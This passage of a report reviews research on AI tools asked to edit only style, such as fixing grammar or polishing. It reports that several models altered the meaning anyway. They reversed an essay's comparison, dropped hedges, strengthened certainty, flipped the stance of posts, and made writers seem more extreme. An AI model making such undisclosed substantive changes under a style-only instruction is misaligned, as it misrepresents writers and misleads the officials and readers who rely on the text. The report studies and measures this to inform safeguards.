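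An official's recommendation is closer to an opinion piece than to a crime report. If the AI adds headings, as many guides to clear writing suggest, it must decide what each paragraph is mainly about. "Flexibility for late applicants" and "Risks of late applications" could both sit above the same paragraph without contradicting it. However, Ecker and colleagues chose headlines that missed the main point, whereas a competent editor would try to capture it. Their samples were also small.

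### Edits that made little difference

Other experiments found that readers ignored distinctions that editors care about. Style guides for journalists treat "may" as a stronger causal claim than "might" or "could". Fredera (2017) describes research in which Adams's team asked people how strong a cause various headlines implied. Participants treated the three words as interchangeable. They rated headlines using them no higher than headlines that only reported a correlation, so any of the three words weakened a causal claim considerably.

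Adams's team concluded that readers sort such claims into three categories: statements that one thing causes another, statements that it *can*, and everything weaker. Rewording a claim within a category has little effect on readers, but moving it to another category changes what they think the evidence shows. On this view, an AI does no harm by replacing "may cause" with "might cause" in a health story, but does a lot by deleting "may". The finding doesn't apply to "The panel may consider late applications", where changing "may" to "might" could remove the panel's permission to consider them.

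Tone can also matter less than experts expect. Researchers disagree about whether corrections of false claims on social media should be blunt or polite and hedged. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) compared the two styles and found hardly any difference in how well they worked.

These are individual null results, and someone looking for them could find many more. Persuasion research as a whole also suggests that such choices usually have little effect. Since the 1960s researchers have compared pairs of messages that differ in some feature, such as rhetorical questions or plain statements, strong or mild language, and a stated or omitted conclusion. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, cover 30 of these choices in 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The median of the 30 average effects is a correlation of about 0.10, on a scale where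 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even that may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

The direction of the effects is also unreliable. A prediction interval is the range in which the effect found in the next similar study will probably fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, this range included both positive and negative values, so the version that usually persuades better will sometimes persuade worse. Knowing more about the audience or the message hardly helped. When researchers looked at combinations of two such conditions, 99% of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects.

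*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects on opinion were small in more realistic experiments where people encountered competing frames.

Even the medium-sized effects are probably larger than copy-editing could produce, because many political frames emphasise different considerations instead of rewording the same fact. For instance, an article may present an extremist group's planned rally as a question of free speech or as a threat to public safety, and switching between the two would mean writing a different article.

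### How small averages allow large exceptions

These reviews are compatible with the striking experiments, because an average correlation of 0.10 is larger than it sounds. Suppose half of a group of directors read one version of a recommendation, the other half read another, and half of all the directors approve it. A correlation of 0.10 would then mean that 55% approved after reading one version and 45% after reading the other. An applicant would care about a difference of that size, though the conversion is only a guide because most of the persuasion studies measured attitudes on a scale.

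The effects also vary widely around the average. The typical prediction interval ran from −0.16 to 0.37. On the same conversion, the version that usually does better could beat the other by 37 percentage points or trail it by 16. Some of this variation comes from the particular messages and topics that researchers chose. The choice between two wordings can therefore matter a great deal, as with the two versions of Mrs. Smith's fire, even though the average effect across all pairs is small. The reviews are strong evidence against general recipes for persuasive writing, but weaker evidence that any given edit is harmless.

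Upbeat phrasing apparently doesn't push readers the same way across varied topics, so even if an AI always prefers it, many of the shifts should cancel out rather than accumulate across a document and across cases. They are less likely to cancel out when an agency makes one kind of decision over and over, because a phrase that makes late applicants look more deserving in one file will probably do the same in the next.

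Competition between frames explains more of the difference. Chong and Druckman (2007) tested frames in debates about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. People who read strong arguments from both sides ended up with more moderate views than those who read only one side. A strong frame still had more influence than a weak one, and repeating a weak frame added little to its effect. Druckman (2004) tested logically equivalent frames, including the disease problem, and found that their effects largely disappeared when people then read the opposite version or discussed the problem with others who had read it.

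In a trial, the lawyers for each side usually describe the same event in different words. The director, however, reads a single recommendation from one official. If the AI has changed "turned down 45" to "funded 15", nobody argues for the original wording, and framing effects tend to be strongest when there is no competing description.

Amsalem and Zoizner's finding of small effects on behaviour is harder to apply, and may be less reassuring than it looks. Voting, donating and protesting take effort and depend on habits and circumstances, so most people won't do them because of a phrase. A director can approve a recommendation just by signing it, which has real consequences for applicants but takes about as little effort as answering a survey question.

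### Which of these edits would a copy-editor make?

The table sorts the main experiments by how likely ordinary editing is to make the change each one tested. The last column is a judgment about the edit, not something the researchers tested.

| Change | Effect on readers | Would a copy-editor make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved to lives lost | Support for the safe programme fell from 72% to 22% | Rarely, though many editors turn negative statements into positive ones |
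| "The candle toppled" to "she toppled the candle" | Average payment rose by 36%, after six such changes | Yes, to make the prose more direct |
| Adding the "search for the truth" ending | Convictions rose from 16% to 29% | No, because it adds an instruction |
| Accurate heading to misleading heading | Correct answers fell from 58% to 46% | Not on purpose, but an editor who adds headings could do it by accident |
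| Moving a name to the top of a ballot | Average gain of 2.5 points, in races where order mattered | Yes, when reordering a list |
| "May" to "might" in a health headline | No clear difference | Yes |

The largest effects come mostly from changes that a careful editor wouldn't make, or would make only by mistake. The verbs in the restaurant story are the main exception. That effect replicated, and writing guides encourage the edit, so the verbs deserve more attention from anyone who writes a style-only rule. *Strategies of blaming on social media* (Hansson, 2023) cites a related experiment on verb forms. Readers were more likely to believe that a politician had done something bad when a description of the misconduct used "was doing" instead of "did". Editors often change "was doing" to "did" to save a word.

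Published experiments also favour wordings that looked likely to affect readers, because researchers usually don't run a study when they expect no effect. An AI tidying a memo doesn't choose edits for their effect on the reader, unless someone has asked it to persuade. Most of its changes will be to commas, spelling and word order that psychologists wouldn't think worth testing, and their average effect is probably well below 0.10.

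That estimate would be hard to confirm at a real agency. Suppose "remains free to consider" raised the chance of approval from 50% to 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 4,350 readers for each version. An agency has only a handful of directors, and each reads a recommendation once.

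## What AI systems change when told to change only the style

An AI tool that corrected only spelling and commas would almost never make an edit like the ones that swayed readers in those experiments. To find out what AI tools do change, researchers give a model human-written texts, ask it to fix the grammar, polish the prose or paraphrase without changing the meaning, and compare the output with the original. These comparisons mainly show how well models follow such instructions. The results vary greatly with the request, the model and the kind of text, and few of the requests match what a careful agency would write.

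### Narrow requests and loose ones

Chen and Chen made the most useful comparison of requests. They asked models to edit online messages in four ways and counted the share of the original words that didn't survive. They also measured how well another model could still rank comments by toxicity after the edit, as a percentage of how well it ranked the originals. Qwen3-14B rewrote the least when asked to polish, and Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the most:

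| Request | Qwen3-14B: words changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity signal kept | Llama-3.1-8B: words changed | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish, keeping the meaning | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| Polish, keeping the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Make it sound more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

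The grammar request worked well with both models. It included the sentence "Do not change anything else", and they changed little else, since online messages contain plenty of real errors. An official who made the same request would probably get back something close to the original draft, but the test can't show that it would still mean the same. Changing "may consider" to "will consider" replaces one word without changing the sentence's toxicity, politeness or topic.

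Looser requests cost more. Across 14 combinations of editor and request, every additional 10% of words changed reduced the toxicity signal by 9.7 percentage points and the politeness signal by 7.8. The same amount of rewriting cost less than one point for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic. Qwen3-14B, which changed 10% of the words when asked to polish, kept between 94% and 105% of all six social signals that Chen and Chen measured. (A figure above 100% means that the reader model ranked the edited messages slightly better than the originals.)

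Which words a model removes also matters. In a control test, translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the words but kept 92% of the toxicity signal. Qwen2.5-7B, asked to polish the messages, changed 25% of the words and kept only 76% of the signal. Unlike translation software, which isn't designed to improve writing, a polishing model removes what style guides discourage. That includes swearing and exclamation marks, which are much of the evidence of anger in an angry message. Llama removed swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%.

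Readers can't fully correct for this, even if they know about it. The researchers told a reader model that an AI had polished the messages and asked it to judge what the original writer felt. The model recovered only 6% of the toxicity signal that Llama's polishing had removed. Retraining a different reader model on polished messages recovered 39%. The rest appears to be lost, because polishing had turned messages that differed in hostility into nearly the same text. A label saying "edited by AI" would therefore do little to help a reader judge how strongly the writer felt.

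Chen and Chen also simulated an office that ranks messages by hostility when half the senders polish theirs with Llama. Among the most hostile senders, 73% of those who hadn't polished their messages ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% of those who had. If the funding agency answered its angriest complaints first, most of those complainants who used a writing tool would lose their priority. Polishing gave senders what they wanted if they asked for a calmer message, but may not have if they asked for a tidier one.

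### A grammar edit that reversed an argument

Abdulhai and colleagues tested longer texts, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it, so the researchers could compare a model's edits with the student's own. They gave the drafts and the expert's comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model (the paper gives its version as 3.5 in some places and 4.5 in others).

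The models received five instructions. Three went well beyond style, asking the models to revise the essay, to expand on its ideas and to complete it from its first paragraph. The fourth told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", though the researchers called it "minimal". Only the fifth, "Revise this essay for grammar", resembles a style-only rule, but unlike Chen and Chen's version, it didn't forbid other changes.

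The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between the embeddings of a draft and its revision roughly measures how much the content changed. The students' own revisions shifted the embeddings short distances in many directions. The models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays.

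When GPT-5 mini revised the essays, the vocabulary changed from the drafts nearly three times as much as when students revised them. Even under the "minimal" instruction, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Under the general instruction, they used more positive and more negative words, while the students' use of emotional language changed by less than 5%.

These averages don't reveal whether a particular claim survived. For that one has to read the edits, and the example in which a grammar edit dropped "perhaps" contains a more serious change. The student was concluding that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars:

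| Student's draft | Claude Haiku's grammar edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "would cause lingering tension" | "would cause tension and last until production costs are reduced" | Adds a claim about when the transition will end |
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Reverses the comparison |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Removes the hedge |
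| No equivalent | "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages" | Turns doubt about the cars into a condition for adopting them |

The second row has the worst change. The student thought the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks, but in the edited sentence the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. The passage now gives this as the reason America isn't ready, though it supports the opposite conclusion. The reversal would be easy to miss because both versions compare the same two things with the same verb and "not". If the official had written that the benefits of a second deadline don't outweigh the drawbacks, a supervisor skimming for altered numbers or missing sentences could easily approve an edit with the opposite meaning.

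The last row is less clear-cut because the student had already written "at this time", which left open the possibility that America would be ready later. The edit makes that possibility the main point.

### How far the essays count as evidence of disobedience

The models also had the expert's comments, so they could have added a claim either by ignoring the grammar instruction or by following the comments. In a second essay, for example, a student opposed self-driving cars and quoted a warning that hackers would take an interest in them. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit added an explanation of what the hackers might do, such as causing collisions. The student's own revision added a similar explanation, so the expert had probably asked for one.

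The comments are less likely to explain the changes to the essay's ending. The student wrote that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" and that the effort should go into human-driven cars and driver education. The grammar edit weakened the prediction to "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term" and added a recommendation for "continuing cautious, well-regulated testing", which the student had never proposed. The student left the concluding paragraph unchanged when revising the essay in response to the same comments.

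Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the instructions without the expert's comments. Judging by the labels on their plots, including the comments raised the average shift for grammar edits from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, using one set of embeddings. A plain request to fix the grammar therefore seems to have changed the essays about a third as much as the published examples suggest, consistent with the small changes Chen and Chen found. An official could still create the same conflict by pasting a supervisor's comments into the request with the draft.

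Embedding distance is also a poor measure of whether an edit changed the writer's position, because it responds to vocabulary and tone as well as to claims. Replacing "perks" with "benefits" throughout an essay might move its embedding without changing the argument. An edit can also change the argument without moving the embedding much. In a first draft, one student weighed both sides and ended by saying they were wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one. In the revision, the student wrote that "we should not popularize self-driven cars" and added a paragraph about lost jobs. Most copy-editors would never change a writer's position that much, yet the students' revisions as a group count as small shifts by this measure.

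The paper reports that models frequently changed the writer's conclusion, even when asked only to correct grammar, but it gives examples rather than a rate. A count of altered claims would be more useful to an agency. All 86 essays were also about one subject. The models' edits tended to favour self-driving cars, but a single topic can't show whether this came from a bias towards new technology, a bias towards optimistic prose or something particular to these essays.

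### Which way the edits lean

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) covered more topics. Nine models were asked to improve Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. (A second task, turning arguments into posts, brought the total to 13 topics and gave similar results.) The models had a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning" and to write two to three sentences. The length requirement may have encouraged them to add material to very short posts. The request was to improve the post, to write a more polished version or to make it more engaging. The last of these goes beyond style.

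The researchers tested whether the edits changed the posts' stance, meaning the position a text takes and how strongly. They trained classifiers to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and subtracted the original's score from the edited version's. If a model made only random errors, these differences would average out to about zero. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the average differed from zero on all six topics. Its edits made posts less favourable to atheism and more favourable to the other five topics, including both Clinton and Trump. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, although a few combinations of model and topic had no clear bias.

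One explanation is that a model's own opinions affect its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this by having each model complete a statement of opinion on each topic. The correlation between these opinions and the biases in the edits was 0.41, so differences in stated opinion account for roughly a sixth of the variation in bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17). On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but edited posts against it.

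A preference for warm, positive language might explain some of the rest. It would help both Clinton and Trump and strengthen religious posts, which often express gratitude or hope. If so, an agency would learn little about how a model's edits will lean by testing its political opinions before buying it, and would do better to test the edits themselves.

These results exclude posts whose stance flipped, because a user would be unlikely to share a post that contradicted their own view. When Gemma 3 12B improved posts that opposed feminism, 61% came out in favour of it, while fewer than 1% of posts in favour came out against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, the figures were 19% and 1%.

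In one example, the original post mocked the idea that ice cracking in summer was "SO ALARMING" and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model returned a serious post about "new research" on thinning Arctic ice, with a hashtag calling for climate action. The sarcasm depended on the capital letters, the double question mark and the hashtag, and when the model removed them, the remaining words made the opposite point.

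Some of the flips are probably errors by the classifiers, which agreed with human labels on about 87% of all the original posts and 82% of those about feminism. The classifiers may also respond to vocabulary as much as to opinion. One post published as an example of "against atheism" is by someone worried about ending up as a vicar. However, when the researchers told Gemma to adopt various ideological viewpoints, the scores moved as expected. For instance, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. So the classifiers do detect stance, even if they misjudge individual posts.

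### How a small lean could grow

A shift too small for one writer to notice could matter more if many people use the same tool and read one another's texts. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this by adapting a standard model of how opinions spread, which the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and then updates it in rounds. The new opinion is a weighted average of the person's starting opinion and the opinions their contacts appear to hold. The weight on the starting opinion, λ, is the person's stubbornness. Because the AI edits every message, people see an altered version of what their contacts think. In the simplest case, it moves each opinion part of the way towards a fixed value, called its neutral point:

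- apparent opinion = *m* × real opinion + (1 − *m*) × neutral point
- new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average apparent opinion of contacts

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, stubbornness is 0.1, *m* is 0.9 and the AI's neutral point is 1. The first edit turns an opinion of 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. After people read one another's edited messages, their opinions move to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.545. Their next messages express this new opinion, and the AI raises those too. The average opinion rises to 0.581 in the second round and 0.611 in the third.

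Each increase is smaller than the last, because people remain partly tied to their starting opinions and the AI has less distance left to move them. Opinions stop changing at about 0.737, a long-run shift of about 0.24, which is nearly five times the effect of a single edit.

If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the long-run shift equals the average single-edit shift multiplied by

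(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

In the example this is 0.9 / 0.19, or about 4.7. With a stubbornness of 0.5 it would be 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91, so the long-run shift would be slightly smaller than the shift from one edit. When *m* is 0.9, the network amplifies the AI's bias only if stubbornness is below about 0.47. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how readily people give up their initial view.

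The researchers also ran simulations on the real connections among about 81,000 Twitter accounts, using shifts estimated from Gemma's real edits. In runs where 60% of users relied on the AI, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the average bias from a single edit. The users' opinions and stubbornness were simulated, and everyone who relied on the AI published its version every time. The result therefore shows what could happen, but doesn't estimate how far AI editing has moved anyone's views.

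Officials at a funding agency learn what counts as a normal recommendation partly by reading old ones. If the AI makes each recommendation slightly warmer towards late applicants, and officials use the edited versions as models the following year, the agency's position could drift. A supervisor who compares each draft with its edited version wouldn't see this, because each comparison would show only the latest small change, not the earlier ones already reflected in the draft.

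### Certainty

The strength of a claim can change even if its direction doesn't. In the paraphrasing experiment by Belem and colleagues, the models differed both in how often they altered the certainty of a scientific finding and in which direction. The last column covers two tasks, paraphrasing a finding and rewriting it as newspaper copy:

| Model | Paraphrased findings with changed certainty | Increases for every decrease, both tasks |
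|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 1.0 |

Three of the five models mostly made claims sound more certain, and the other two made them more certain about as often as less certain. Hedged sentences were the most likely to be strengthened. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened between half and three-quarters of the scientific findings that had expressed the least certainty. An official who carefully chooses "suggests" or "may have contributed" is therefore more likely to have their meaning changed than one who writes without hedging.

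These percentages depend on how one judges whether certainty has changed. Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare each pair of sentences twice, once in each order, without telling it which was the original. They checked its answers against those of 129 people on 240 pairs. The people agreed with one another only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI judge matched their average opinion more closely than a typical individual did. The measure is therefore about as good as a human one, but many of the changes it counts must be slight enough for reasonable readers to dispute.

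The researchers also tested whether models strengthen the claims they believe, and found essentially no relationship. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a moderate link for stance, but the two results are compatible. A model could favour its own side on contested political questions while strengthening scientific claims whether or not it believes them. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this from science journalism, which tends to drop hedges. Training that rewards decisive answers is another possible cause, though their experiments didn't test it.

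Texts often go through more than one round of editing. An official, a supervisor and someone preparing a briefing might each edit the same recommendation. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times, scientific findings changed mostly in the first round and little after that, but sentences from radiology reports kept getting more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

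The radiology reports had about three times as many hedges per hundred words, which gave the models more to remove each time. If that is the reason, a heavily qualified recommendation would also risk losing its qualifications through repeated editing. A simple precaution is to run the tool once, on the official's own draft, and make later corrections by hand.

*Possible or Definite?*, a separate benchmark, found a similar problem in longer clinical documents. It tested three models on 1,200 documents with 9,184 marked expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". Without a specific warning, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of these expressions into definite statements. The tasks were summarising a record for another clinician and rewriting it for a patient. Both involve far more change than polishing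 does, so the rates are better evidence of the direction of the errors than of how often a grammar check would cause one.

### Telling the model to be careful

Belem and colleagues tried to reduce such changes by adding three instructions to their requests, one after another: preserve the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and don't change the certainty. Together, these reduced the share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over the five models. For rewrites as newspaper copy, the share fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

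The instruction about certainty also balanced the changes, so that the models weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. That would help an agency's totals across many similar cases more than it would help an individual applicant, because the models still made about four in ten findings either more certain or less certain than the researchers who wrote them had intended.

Other attempts to instruct the models had similarly mixed results. In *Possible or Definite?*, an explicit instruction to preserve uncertain statements didn't fully prevent distortion. The posts that Tsirtsis and colleagues studied shifted even though the models were told to keep the user's meaning. When Chen and Chen asked for polishing that preserved the writer's exact tone, Qwen3-14B changed only 2% of the words, less than when it corrected grammar. Llama still changed 37%, about as much as without the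 instruction, although it kept more of the toxicity signal.

Narrowing the task seems to work better than adding a warning to a broad one. Telling Llama to "fix only the grammar, spelling and punctuation" reduced its changes from 36% of the words to 6%, while telling it to "preserve the writer's exact tone" didn't reduce them at all. This is probably because a model can correct grammar one error at a time. To preserve the tone while improving the prose, it has to judge which rough phrases the writer intended, which is often unclear from the text alone.

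### Which models the researchers tested

Most of this evidence comes from small or inexpensive models. Chen and Chen used four that anyone can download, the largest with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Eight of the nine models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested were also downloadable. None of the five studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the error rates they report shouldn't be taken as estimates for those models.

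The studies include some comparisons between weaker and stronger models. On posts opposing feminism, GPT-5.6 Luna flipped the stance about a third as often as Gemma 3 12B did. It had no such advantage over gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model, which flipped 17% of those posts. All nine models were more likely to flip posts on this topic towards feminism than away from it.

Belem and colleagues repeated two of their tasks with larger models from three companies. For newspaper rewriting, the share of findings with altered certainty fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It rose slightly from 44.3% with GPT-5.4 nano to 46.1% with the full GPT-5.4, but most of the larger model's changes made claims less certain. On radiology sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 did only slightly better than Claude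 Haiku 4.5, altering 27.4% of them compared with 29.1%.

Greater capability therefore reduced the errors in some cases without eliminating them. That may be partly because the requests were loose. A capable writer who follows newspaper conventions will change how a finding sounds. Human-written news versions of the same findings also altered certainty, though only in 23.9% of cases. A stronger model might do much better if asked to correct grammar and change nothing else. The right answer to that request is clearer, and even the small models changed few words when given it.

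An agency could test its own tool by running 50 old recommendations through it with the exact instruction that officials use, then having the people who wrote them mark every change to a claim, a hedge or a word such as "may" or "must". If they found no such changes in 50 typical documents, the tool would probably make them in fewer than about 6% of documents. The agency would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced the model, since one model in these studies changed 2% of the words and another changed 37% in response to the same instruction.

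## Experiments with writers who approve AI edits and people who read them

Under a style-only rule, the official reads an AI's edit before it goes to the director and can correct or reject it, so the model's mistakes affect the decision only if they get past that review. To test whether they do, researchers let writers edit and approve AI text, then show the approved version and the writer's own version to readers who don't know which is which.

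In the most thorough test of this kind, Röttger and colleagues ran three studies with a total of 2,939 writers, then two with only readers.

### The main study

In the first study, 1,501 UK adults each gave opinions on three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The writer edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose whether they would rather use their own paragraph or the AI's to explain their view to someone.

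Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs, about ten per paragraph. They answered 29 questions about the text and its writer without being told that an AI might have been involved. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, because people don't usually send the version they like less. A person had checked each remaining AI text and was content to use it.

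Writers edited the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases, and the median edited paragraph was still about 96% similar to the AI's version, character by character. The researchers repeated the analysis with the AI's unedited text and got essentially the same results, so the writers' corrections had done very little to bring the text back towards their own.

Readers thought the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs were 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. They also found them more optimistic and less angry, and took them for richer and better educated people. Röttger and colleagues separately asked the writers how far they would accept an AI changing their writing in such ways:

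| How the text or writer seemed with AI | Average shift | Writers' acceptance of such a shift (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Most writers, then, objected to seeming more extreme but approved text that had this effect.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' judgments of the writers with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the readers less accurate. This is evidence against the idea that the AI corrected a false impression, even though writers preferred its paragraph in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

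The AI also made writers harder to tell apart by how confident they sounded. Those whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded very confident (at the 90th) gained 2.6. Part of this gap may be a statistical artefact, since a text that gets unusually low ratings the first time tends to get more ordinary ones the next. However, confidence ratings were also less spread out for the AI versions. A director who looks for hesitant recommendations to question would therefore find fewer.

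### When the AI starts from a finished paragraph

These results combine all three kinds of input, and two of them give the model little text to polish. A model that receives only a rating, such as 80, or a few bullet points has to supply most of the wording and often some of the reasons. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating and 10.2 when it had bullet points. When it had the writer's complete paragraph, the average shift was 6.0 points if asked to "improve" it and 4.8 if asked to "rewrite" it.

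The last two figures are the most relevant to a style-only rule. They show that starting from the writer's own text roughly halves the distortion but doesn't remove it, even after the writer approves the result. A careful agency would probably see less distortion, because both requests were much looser than "fix only the grammar".

The averages also ignore the direction of each shift and count every quality equally, so a gain in clarity counts as much as an equal gain in extremity. If the shifts in extremity and confidence shrank in proportion to the average, an AI that worked from a full paragraph would make the writer seem about 3 points more extreme and 5 points more confident. Readers' confidence ratings for the human paragraphs had a standard deviation of 24 points, so nobody would notice a 5-point shift in a single memo, though it would be easier to see in the average of several hundred.

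### Why writers let the changes through

Writers may not have known that AI can make them look more extreme, or they may have knowingly accepted this for clearer prose. To find out, Röttger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning, for example that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions.

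The warnings did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it. The study had about 160 writers for each warning, so it could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but not one so large that most people started editing.

The result is evidence against the generic notices that many AI products display. It is weaker evidence about warnings that point to a particular word, because Röttger and colleagues tested only generic notices. After the US rulemakers pointed out the word "should" in Rule 56, for example, they heard from dozens of people about it. An official who is told only that "AI may change your meaning" has to search two pages for the problem, but can see it immediately in a marked-up draft with "may" struck out and "will" in its place.

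They also acknowledge that people with more at stake might check more carefully. Abdulhai and colleagues provide some evidence from a professional setting, reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Senior researchers can see who wrote each review, and the conference bars reviewers from generating reviews with AI. Detection software still classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Among papers with one AI-generated review and one human-written review, the AI-generated reviews gave scores that averaged one point higher.

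This suggests that a professional reputation isn't always enough to make people check what they sign. It doesn't prove that AI raised the scores, because reviewers who hand over their work may already be more generous or less attentive. These reviewers had also let the AI write the review, which no style-only rule would allow.

### Keeping the writer's stance

If writers won't correct the distortion, the tool's developer could try to prevent it. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They focused on political extremity, which writers particularly disliked, and gave the models only bullet points because the distortion was worst with that input.

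The first method was to tell the model, in a 113-word instruction, that AI assistance makes people seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. The effect on perceived extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Such instructions have also had mixed results when no human reviews the output.

The second method, called reranking, took the judgment away from the model that wrote the text. The researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two further models. One predicted how extreme readers would find a given paragraph, and the other predicted from the bullet points how extreme they would have found the paragraph the writer would write unaided. The writing model then produced ten candidate paragraphs, and the system picked the one whose predicted extremity was closest to the writer's.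 (It penalised candidates that were too extreme more heavily than those that were too moderate, because more writers objected to the former.)

Reranking reduced the effect on extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without reranking. The selected paragraphs also lost about a quarter of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity, and a sixth of the gain in apparent knowledge. Readers tend to think a writer who sounds clear and confident holds a stronger view, so a filter that reduces one of these impressions also weakens the others.

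This is a reason for a company that sells writing tools not to use such a filter. An agency, however, doesn't need its officials to love the edited text, and it loses little if they accept fewer edits because the edits are less flattering.

Reranking might also work better for polishing than it did in this experiment. The system had to predict from bullet points how the writer would come across, and on test data those predictions were off by an average of 9.3 points, compared with 6.2 for predictions from finished paragraphs. An official who asks for polishing has already written a draft, so the system could score the draft and the edits with the same model and compare them. Nobody has shown that this would reduce the distortion further, and a version for the agency would need ratings of recommendations instead of political opinions.

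### Trust and persuasion

A director might notice that a recommendation sounds confident and still decide the case on its merits. In their last two studies, Röttger and colleagues therefore tested whether AI assistance affects what readers do and believe.

In one experiment, 802 readers played a trust game. They received 20p and decided how much to give to the author of a paragraph. They were told that the author would get three times that amount and could return some. Readers gave 1.56p more to authors who had used AI. In the other experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones.

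Both effects depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impressions in the main study. The researchers had selected the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least:

| Advantage of AI-assisted over human text | Least distorted pairs | Most distorted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Money given to the author | 0.58p | 2.49p |
| Shift in readers' agreement | No significant difference | 2.87 points |

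The results in the left-hand column are encouraging for a style-only rule. When AI text gave much the same impression as the writer's own text, it was no more persuasive, and its advantage in trust was small.

It is too early to conclude that an editor that leaves readers' impressions unchanged also leaves persuasion unchanged. Röttger and colleagues sorted existing pairs by distortion rather than removing the distortion from a text. The AI changed weak writing the most, so the least distorted pairs probably include many people who wrote well unaided. The AI may have had no advantage over them because they were already persuasive. The measure of distortion also included how clear and informative the text was, so some of the readers who moved 2.87 points further may have responded to better reasons, which is desirable. All 400 AI paragraphs started from bullet points, so none was an example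 of polishing.

### Writers who asked for advice and kept the pen

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave a random 55 access to GPT-4o mini and let them choose how to use it.

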